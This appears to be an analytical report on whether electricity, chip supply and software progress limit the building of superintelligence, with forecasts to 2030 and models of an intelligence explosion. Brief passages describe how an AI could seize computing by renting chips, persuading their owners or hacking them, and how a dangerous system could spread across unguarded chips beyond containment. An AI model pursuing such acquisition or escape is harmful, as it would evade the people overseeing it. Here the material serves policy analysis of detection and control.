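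Current chips suit collective superintelligence better than the other forms Bostrom describes. The five largest AI developers have perhaps 10,000 employees in total, based on Epoch AI's rough count for the leading labs, so 1% of 100 million AI workers would outnumber them a hundredfold. The copies would also share the same weights, so a single update could benefit all of them.

A speed superintelligence is harder to build because buying more chips is not enough. Existing models on special hardware already think about a hundred times as fast as people and write far faster than anyone can read, but they are still worse than people at many tasks. Larger models could think better but would be slower. By the square-root rule, a model with a hundred times as many active weights would think a tenth as fast on the same kind of hardware.

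## Is there enough electricity and chip production for superintelligence?

Every extra AI worker needs chips and electricity. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from today's kind of chip would need at least 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. They called this a hard limit in their preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, but only a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier in the published version.

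Their "Erasi equation" (for Energy Requirement of Artificial Superintelligence) multiplies four numbers:

E_ASI = E_brain × f × G × s

| Input | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_brain | Power of one human brain | 12 W | Their estimate |
| f | Energy a computer needs to match one joule of brain activity | 2.7 × 10^13 | A detailed brain simulation |
| G | Number of brains to outdo | 8 × 10^9, or 1 | World population, or one person |
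| s | Margin of superiority | 3 | A chimpanzee's brain is a third the size of ours |

If G is 8 billion, the result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the sun's output. If G is 1, the result is 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the US generating capacity in 2022 (1.2 × 10^12 watts).

Nearly all of this results from the value of *f*, which is based on a simulation by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. The project simulated 10 million neurons of mouse cortex in great detail, on a computer that drew 270 kilowatts and took over eight hours to simulate one second. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to the 10^11 neurons of a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts (GW), and divide by 12 watts. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than a brain. They give the result of the division as 9 × 10^8, but 2.7 GW divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10^8, so *f* is four times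 too high by their own inputs. After correction, the easier target still requires 200 times US capacity.

The more serious flaw is the assumption that a machine as intelligent as a brain must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of one. Stiefel and Coggan argue that equal intelligence requires equally complex computation, and they rule out clever programming as a shortcut. They accept that a machine that matched the brain without copying its biology might be a thousand times more efficient, but say this would not solve the problem. For a machine equivalent to a single brain, it would mostly solve it. With the division corrected and *f* a thousand times smaller, a system three times as capable as one brain would need about 240 GW, a fifth of US capacity.

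Imitating one kind of machine on another takes a lot of energy, whether a chip imitates a brain or a brain imitates a chip. A person might take a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers by hand, and the brain uses 1,200 joules in that time. A Rubin chip does a similar multiplication with about 10^-13 joules. By Stiefel and Coggan's method, the chip would be 10^16 times as efficient as the brain, but this figure is no better a measure of intelligence per joule than theirs.

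### The equation with 2026 hardware

A fairer value of *f* is the computing per joule that might be enough to do the brain's work, divided by the computing per joule that chips deliver. At FP8 precision and 40% utilisation, NVIDIA's 100-megawatt reference site does 2.8 × 10^12 useful operations per joule. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a 20-watt brain does 5 × 10^13, so *f* is about 18. The last three rows of the table also assume a 20-watt brain and cover Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

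| Basis for f | f | Three times one brain | Three times 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 × 10^13 | 970 TW | 7.8 × 10^12 TW |
| Division corrected | 6.8 × 10^12 | 240 TW | 1.9 × 10^12 TW |
| Corrected, without copying the biology | 6.8 × 10^9 | 240 GW | 1.9 × 10^9 TW |
| 2026 chips, brain at 10^17 FLOP/s | 1,800 | 110 kW | 860 TW |
| 2026 chips, brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | 18 | 1.1 kW | 8.6 TW |
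| 2026 chips, brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.18 | 11 W | 86 GW |

By the central estimate, a machine would need about as much power as a small electric heater uses to outdo one brain, and seven times the US generating capacity of 1.2 terawatts (TW) to outdo all of humanity.

These figures leave out memory. A single network with as many weights as the brain has synapses would occupy five racks and draw 900 kilowatts, under 1% of the reference site's power. Eight billion such networks, each with different weights, would need 7,200 TW. Part of Stiefel and Coggan's conclusion therefore still holds, since nobody could use today's chips to power a separate artificial brain for every living person. Simulating even one human brain at full speed and in Blue Brain's level of detail is also far out of reach.

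A superintelligence doesn't need to do either. It only has to outperform the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Matching humanity's combined brainpower is a much higher bar, since most of that brainpower goes to seeing, moving and daily life. If a million brains were enough for G, the central estimate would be 1.1 GW. The previous section's estimate of AI workers suggests a similar power requirement. If 3.4 million accelerators can run 100 million workers, and each accelerator needs about 3 kilowatts of site power, a worker takes about 100 watts. With 5 million to 7 billion workers, the range is 1.5 watts to 2 kilowatts each. This estimate covers only tasks that current models can do.

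### How much capacity exists

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre already has close to 1.1 GW of power available for computing hardware. It bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling and other equipment typically add another 20 to 40%.

| Site | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
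|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Not among the five largest |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Not in the top three | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | Not in the top three | 1,750 MW in 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | Not in the top three | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. About 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

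Epoch AI finds that since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven, which implies that computing per watt grew by about 43% a year, close to the long-run trend for chips. Current plans suggest that power will grow more slowly. If the record doubled every ten months from New Carlisle's present size, it would reach about 3.6 GW by the second quarter of 2028, when Microsoft expects to complete its 2.3 GW Wisconsin site. A developer could still complete a larger site by then that it has not yet started, but it would have to build quickly.

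All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks and cooling. Its *AI Chip Sales* puts the multiplier at roughly two, which would lower the total to about 24 GW. Actual consumption is lower still because the chips rarely all run at full load at once.

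Chip supply is growing faster than power. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Some of Epoch's data suggest that growth has slowed further, but this could be due to chance or a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips began.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* put the total delivered worldwide by late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. In November 2026, ITPro reported 15.8 million at the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks. In September, when Epoch AI tracked 86 sites, they held an estimated 44% of global AI computing, according to *AI data centers*. If that share still holds, the world has about 36 million H100-equivalents, 2.4 times as many as a year earlier. At 1,979 teraFLOP/s each in FP8 and 40% utilisation, they could do as much arithmetic as 28 million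 brains, by Carlsmith's central estimate.

### What holds back growth

Developers can work around a slow grid connection in months, while a new chip factory takes years. Packaging and memory fall somewhere in between.

Companies that cannot get a grid connection soon enough often burn natural gas on site. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days this way. Hundreds of such sites would be harder to power with gas. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that turbines and transformers became scarcer over the past year and that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. An AI data centre's power demand also swings faster than a gas plant can easily follow, so developers increasingly need batteries as well.

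Owners of AI data centers can afford expensive power because their hardware costs much more than their electricity. Epoch AI puts New Carlisle's capital cost at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power costs just under $1 billion a year. If the equipment lasts five years, leaving it idle for one wastes $7 billion, so its owner would gain by paying several times the usual price for power to start a year earlier.

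The existing grid may also have spare capacity, because its operators build it for the few hours of highest demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that data centres could free up 76 GW by cutting their annual consumption by 0.25% at peak times, the equivalent of about 22 hours a year at full power. He adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

Large US data centres take between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, according to Epoch AI's data-centre hub. Nuclear power will probably come too late to add much to the electricity supply this decade. The IEA counts conditional agreements for 45 GW of small reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but these agreements do not oblige anyone to finish a reactor.

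**Advanced packaging** joins an AI chip's processor to its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through a thin layer of silicon that holds dense wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies it as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Packaging later fell from 19% to 15% of spending on AI chip components, which is consistent with an easing shortage, although spending shares also depend on prices and designs.

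**High-bandwidth memory (HBM).** Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of that spending between early 2024 and late 2025. In 2026, the computer industry ran short of memory. HBM uses the same basic memory cells as ordinary computer memory, and manufacturers that switch production to HBM have less capacity for everything else.

The shortage has already affected scientific computing. Only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 list in November 2026, the fewest in its history. ITPro reports that TOP500 blames the AI boom, saying that the largest cloud companies are buying up memory and other components. Some laboratories may also be waiting for the next generation of hardware, so the shortage may not explain the whole drop.

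AI companies still got more chips. Shipments of Google's TPU accelerators through Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, and Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing capacity doubled. So far, the shortage seems to have hurt buyers outside AI more than AI companies.

The four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS chip packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor manufacturing, according to Epoch AI. Nearly any increase in packaging or HBM therefore requires new production lines, while AI companies can still get more processors by outbidding phone and laptop makers. Taking all of the advanced processor capacity would increase AI's share about eightfold. If AI computing grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach that limit in a little over two years, or later if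 each silicon wafer delivered more computing. Further growth would depend on new factories, which cost tens of billions of dollars each.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that TSMC has the vast majority of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity. A war or earthquake in Taiwan could therefore stop most of the growth in AI hardware, even if there were enough electricity. Access to chips also differs greatly between countries. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

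Data centres in orbit, which Google and SpaceX have both proposed, would relieve only the shortage of electricity. In a suitable orbit, sunlight is nearly constant at 1,360 watts per square metre, so 1 GW would take about 2.5 square kilometres of solar cells at 30% efficiency. Heat can leave only as radiation in a vacuum. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so the site would also need at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiators. This is physically possible, but the cost is hard to justify. If everything weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which is optimistic, a 1 GW site would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Launching it at $2,000 per kilogram would cost $20 billion, while a year of electricity on the ground costs about $0.9 billion. Launch prices would have to fall at least tenfold for the idea to make financial sense, and technicians still couldn't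 easily replace a failed chip.

### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030. It assumed that training runs would keep growing fourfold a year, and that better chips, lower precision and longer runs would hold the power needed for that run to about 6 GW. The study projected single sites of 1 to 5 GW by 2030, with training spread over several sites if one could not supply enough power.

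The forecast for sites has held up well. One site has passed 1 GW four years before the deadline, and the largest planned for 2028 is near the middle of the forecast range. Training compute also grew at the forecast rate at first, rising about 25-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in 2026, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because companies disclose less than they used to. Reaching 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030 would require threefold growth a year from Grok 4.

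A forecast of total electricity use did much worse. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* repeats an estimate that the world's data centres could use nearly 1,050 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026. They used about 415 TWh in 2024, and the IEA reports 17% growth in 2025, which brings the total to about 490 TWh. Use would have to more than double in one year to meet the forecast.

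The newest projections for 2030 differ. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to double by then and the use of AI-focused ones to triple. Doubling 490 TWh gives an average of about 110 GW for all the world's data centres. *Powering Data* (Kim, Partogi and Wagner, 2026), which draws on the IEA and other forecasters, shows US use rising by 240 TWh, or 130%. That would bring the US average to about 49 GW. Ostrovsky, by contrast, expects AI data centres in the United States alone to need up to 100 GW if current trends continue, and a single training run to need 10 GW. The largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW, so that run would probably have to draw on several plants or sites.

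Part of the gap is because Ostrovsky's figure is for capacity and the others are for average use. But even at 60% of capacity, 100 GW of AI data centres would use 60 GW, more than the 49 GW that the other projection gives for all US data centres combined. The methods also differ. Mytton explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA builds up its total from equipment shipments and assumptions about how heavily the machines are used, whereas Ostrovsky extends the recent trend. The IEA also gives considerable weight to shortages of turbines, transformers and grid connections. Its projection seems too low if chip sales keep growing at close to their present rate.

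Extrapolating the growth in chips gives a far higher figure than any of these. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030 and chips became 40% more efficient each year, the power required would rise from 30 GW in 2025 to about 545 GW. That is about 15% of the average output of all the world's power stations today. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, the additional sites would cost about $16 trillion.

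### Limits of physics, time and money

No physical law rules out using even 8.6 TW, the power that the revised equation gives for outdoing all of humanity. That is about 2.4 times the world's present electricity production, but only a twenty-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A 15-fold gain in chip efficiency, about what the industry's roadmap might allow, would reduce it to less than 600 GW.

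Money will restrict growth much sooner. Five large technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. If they spent all $700 billion on sites like New Carlisle, they would add 22 GW a year. Spending at that level until 2030 could pay for Ostrovsky's 100 GW, but not for the 545 GW that the chip trend implies.

The companies are already near the limit of what they can pay from their own income. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and the companies can borrow more, but lenders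 will eventually want revenue that justifies the debt.

Even an AI developer with unlimited money would have to wait for new factories, electrical transformers and buildings. An advanced AI might shorten those delays with better designs and planning, but workers and machines would still have to make and install the equipment. Within weeks, an AI system could gain much more computing power only from existing chips, by renting them, persuading their owners to hand them over, or hacking into them.

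## Can better software make up for limited hardware?

Better software has cut the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of ability about threefold each year. Ten years at that rate would be equivalent to having about 59,000 times as much hardware, while conventional chips may have only a 240- to 310-fold gain in efficiency left. But much of the past gain from software appeared only because models were also growing, so software progress might slow if the hardware stopped growing.

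### How fast the need for computing falls

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less training compute to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. Researchers often express it as *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from software. If a training run uses 10^26 FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

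The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They used over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Their 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. According to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, they warned that the method does not measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics.

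Estimates that include such tasks are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines scores from many tests. It uses the different sizes of Meta's early Llama models to estimate how much computing alone raises ability, and attributes the rest of the improvement to software. By this method, the computing needed for a given ability falls four- to eightfold each year, although some of the intervals run from one to ten. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists two figures for the whole process of building a model: 3.5-fold from Parker Whitfill and two co-authors, and tenfold from Epoch AI.

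The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. The estimate is based on how quickly later models matched an earlier one while using less computing between 2023 and 2025. A commenter objected that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could beat them easily.

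Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier, took 30.8 million on faster chips. An elevenfold reduction in five months would amount to more than 300-fold a year, far above even MIRI's estimate.

Running a finished model has also become cheaper. The previous estimate of a 13-fold annual fall in the cost of a given level of performance reflects cheaper hardware and stronger competition as well as better software. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT tried to isolate the effect of software. They looked only at open models, which any company can run, and took the lowest price for each, assuming that competition keeps it close to the running cost. They used prices from about mid-2025 for all the models, so that old and new ones would be running on similar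 hardware. When they grouped models by test score, prices fell about 12-fold a year. A regression that included less efficient models gave a three- to fourfold annual fall. Their final estimate was three- to tenfold a year. Prices for reading tokens fell almost twice as fast as prices for writing them, so AI workers that write long chains of reasoning gain less than average.

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI and its safety, compared three published rates of algorithmic progress in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. They imply that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one rate covers predicting text, another comes from the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

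| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training to predict text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training, measured by test scores | 4- to 8-fold |
| Epoch AI | The whole process of building a model | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open models | 3- to 10-fold |

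A factor of about three seems the safest figure for frontier training. It probably omits much of what developers have gained since 2023 from reasoning and other later stages of training, so the true rate for useful abilities may well be higher.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Another study from MIT suggests that a developer with a thousand chips doesn't benefit as much from better software as one with a million. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changing one part of the recipe at a time, to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

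Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary, to the *transformer*, which compares each token directly with earlier ones and underlies today's language models. Together, the changes saved a factor of 7.9 at small scale, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate savings. The total stayed under 100 even after adding rough figures from other studies for better data and mixture-of-experts designs.

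The missing gain seems to come from improvements whose benefit depends on scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending that trend to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, gives a factor of 352. Developers also learned to divide a given amount of computing better between a larger model and more data, which multiplies the gain by 3.7 at that scale. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360. The transformer and the better division of computing account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

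The factor of 352 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million weights. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out most improvements in data. Its main conclusion still held when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two trends by a quarter.

Their results also show how growth in hardware can look like progress in software. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts model every year and only adds computing power. The developer's software would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, which falls further behind as the scale grows, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer.

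Better software has therefore helped least where hardware is most limited. For small models, the upper estimate is a 100-fold gain over the 11 years to 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern, since Epoch AI notes that the innovations that helped it most work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that regulation to slow algorithmic progress will probably fail if it doesn't also limit the growth of computing.

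### How much room is left?

Forethought estimated in 2025 how far AI could progress before reaching physical limits, in orders of magnitude of effective compute.

| Source of gain | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|
| Software | About 12 |
| Chip technology | 2 with conventional transistors, about 6 near the Landauer limit |
| More chips, powered from sunlight on Earth | About 5 |
| More chips, powered by the sun's whole output | A further 9 |

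The first three rows add up to 23 orders of magnitude if chips approach the Landauer limit. Software accounts for about half of that, and its figure is the least certain.

Forethought's estimate starts from the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime's learning. It assumed that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would take 10^29 FLOP to train, because it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. If the model were about as useful per operation as a person, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. Forethought added another four to ten orders of magnitude to allow for learning more efficient than a person's, since people spend little of their lives in focused study, learn from poor material and have brains that evolved under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

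The figure of 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6 looks too high for a model of this period. All the AI chips in the world in late 2026, about 36 million H100-equivalents, would need roughly 40 days to do that much computation at 40% of their FP8 peak. The largest known training run, for Grok 4, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The lifetime figure could also be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

| Training run compared | Lifetime learning | Gap | With 4 to 10 more |
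|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP (Forethought) | 10^24 FLOP | 5 | 9 to 15 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 10^24 FLOP | 2.7 | 7 to 13 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 0.7 | 5 to 11 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 7 | 11 to 17 |

The comparison also assumes that the model and the person are equally capable. If the model is worse than a person at much of what matters, matching the person with the same methods would take more computing, and the room for improvement would be larger.

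The additional four to ten orders of magnitude are the weakest part of Forethought's estimate. They are a judgment about a learner that nobody has built and rely on multiplying several advantages. Better teaching and a better brain design might each save a factor of 100, but the savings could overlap, as savings did in the small-model experiments. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* expected software to contribute only one to three orders of magnitude before progress had to wait for slow and expensive hardware changes. That is also a judgment, but it concerns what could happen within a year or so, while Forethought's figure is for the ultimate limit.

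The energy figure assumes that AI's share of electricity could grow 100-fold and that solar power could multiply the economy's energy supply by 3,000. Multiplying present electricity production by 3,000 would give about 11,000 terawatts, or 6% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels of ordinary efficiency would have to cover about a quarter of the planet to produce that much. This is physically possible, but other uses of the land would matter more long before that point.

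None of these ceilings sets a date. At threefold a year, 12 orders of magnitude of software progress would take 25 years.

### How little hardware could be enough?

Byrnes expects a much more sudden change. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become superintelligent and that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, will need "frighteningly little" computing. He thought a human-level AI running at human speed might need only one consumer gaming GPU.

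His main evidence is the human cortex, a fairly uniform sheet of tissue built from a small genome. People used it to learn to farm, do science and fly to the moon without any redesign. He infers that a learning algorithm capable of all this exists, and he thinks it is simple enough for people to find. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), he estimates how much computing it would need. Starting from Carlsmith's count of spikes through synapses, he narrows the range to 10^13 to 10^14 per second and treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 gaming card does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly below that bound.

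Byrnes also claims that training would take about a thousandth of the computation developers used for language models in 2022. If the comparison is with GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. One gaming card running at full speed would need nearly eight years to do it. He expects training to take perhaps two weeks, which would require about 200 cards, enough for a small server room.

Byrnes's claim is plausible for arithmetic, since the brain's energy budget favours the lower part of Carlsmith's range, but memory is a harder problem. The card holds 24 GB, about a 4,000th of the 100 TB that a brain-sized network needs. A commenter on the post added that the brain's operations are very sparse, which GPUs handle badly. Byrnes can be right only if his algorithm stores knowledge far more compactly than one number per synapse. That may be possible, but nobody has shown how.

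The opposing view is that abilities come mainly from scale. Most of the transformer's advantage comes from large training runs, and several rival designs have matched it without clearly beating it. Decades of work on the brain have produced no algorithm like the one Byrnes describes. He replies that some simple ideas took a long time to find, and that the brain proves this algorithm exists. But the brain runs its compact design on 10^14 or more synapses, so it is weak evidence that such an algorithm could run on a gaming card.

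Small current models support part of each view. In the data that Gundlach and colleagues collected on open models, the number of active weights needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, has fallen over time. So a smaller machine can later do what once took a large one. But developers train many small models on the output of a larger one, a method called *distillation*, and making the larger model took a lot of hardware. A count of active weights also understates the memory that a mixture-of-experts model needs. For example, the gaming card could not hold all 500 GB of Kimi K2.5.

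Each view implies something different about control:

| | Abilities need scale | A compact algorithm is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Who could build it | A few companies with very large sites | Perhaps tens of thousands of groups |
| How to detect it | Power use, chip sales, satellite images | Following research, with little to see from outside |
| How to contain it | Cut the site's power or links | Find every copy on ordinary computers |
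| Effect of limiting chips | Slows both training and software progress | Small, because enough chips already exist |

Byrnes estimates that the world's present AI chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level minds. At 10^14 FLOP/s per mind, a stock of 36 million H100-equivalents running at 10^15 FLOP/s each could run 360 million. If someone found a compact algorithm, a dangerous system could spread across all those chips, and their owners would have had no reason to guard them against it. Byrnes therefore thinks that safety work has to come before the new algorithm looks important.

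For the next few years, it seems more likely that a company will create a dangerous ability on a very large machine and others will then reproduce it on smaller ones. Monitoring large sites would work at first. But if regulators watch every training run above 10^26 FLOP and the computing needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, an unmonitored run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough after five years. At MIRI's catch-up rate, the same drop would take two years or less. MIRI's method may exaggerate progress at the frontier, but it measures something close to what regulators need to know: how soon others can copy the leading company.

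### Can research speed up without more chips?

An AI that did all the work of AI researchers could improve its own software, run more copies of itself on the same chips, and so improve the software even faster. This feedback loop is called a *software intelligence explosion*. The usual objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips.

Suppose a laboratory can use 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments, and its best model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It can test two ideas a year at that scale, or 2,000 with a thousandth of the compute each. A million AI researchers could choose and design those tests more carefully, but they could not run more of them. Small tests can also mislead. At small scale, the transformer looked only eight times as efficient as the LSTM, understating its advantage at larger scales.

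Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and compute to measure how easily one can replace the other. It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company raises its compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer one limits the result.

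Take a laboratory in which both inputs start at 1 and count equally, and multiply the labour by 100 while the chips stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, research effort is

(½ × √1 + ½ × √100)² ≈ 30

With an elasticity of 0.5, it is

1 ÷ (½ ÷ 1 + ½ ÷ 100) ≈ 2

In the second case even infinite labour would only double the effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into a model of software progress:

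rate of improvement = constant × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

*A* is the efficiency of the software, φ describes how past progress affects new discoveries, and λ is lower when many researchers duplicate one another's work. If labour and compute are substitutes, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. If they are complements, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Such a high φ is hard to believe, because a fixed team of humans would then also produce an explosion.

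One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and computing per employee rose by an even larger proportion. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so the two look like strong substitutes. The study then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best AI model, which become more expensive as models grow. Under this assumption, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the study's economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

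The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company and year. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of large experiments, so the data contain no information about how companies traded off experiments against staff. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

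Tom Davidson of Forethought has replied to the objection by arguing that bottlenecks may not limit progress until late. The formula shows how that could happen. The table shows research effort relative to its starting level, with the chips held fixed.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
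| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity is 0.9, limited compute eventually stops the process, but research effort could rise several hundredfold first. Whether limited compute prevents a dangerous acceleration therefore depends on how far the elasticity is below 1 and how much weight compute has in the formula. Current data are much too poor to tell whether it would.

Human labour can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Greater efficiency allows more AI research on the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an AI does little to speed up those remaining human tasks. But the paper's model leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it does not resolve the objection about chips.

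### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the question of elasticity by measuring the whole loop. They ask whether better AI speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in chips or staff. Their condition multiplies three terms:

(return to research) × (research gain per point of AI ability) × (points of ability per unit of software progress) > 1

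The paper measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points, and the paper assumes that doubling software efficiency does the same. It sets the return to research at 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, because both seem to have tripled each year. Each 4.5-point gain therefore requires twice the research effort, or about 15% more per point.

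Most evidence for the actual rise comes from the laboratories. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound rise of 9% per point, well below the threshold, which would have taken a roughly tenfold gain to pass.

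Even 9% is probably too high. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. Staff time is also only one part of research. Suppose it accounts for a third of the cost, as in one estimate for training models. If each input's importance matches its share of the cost, as is usually assumed, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by a factor of 1.6, or about 3% per point.

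Other measurements by the laboratories show rapid change but are harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in research, its Mythos Preview model beat people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the models are valuable to researchers, but running them now uses chips that experiments also need.

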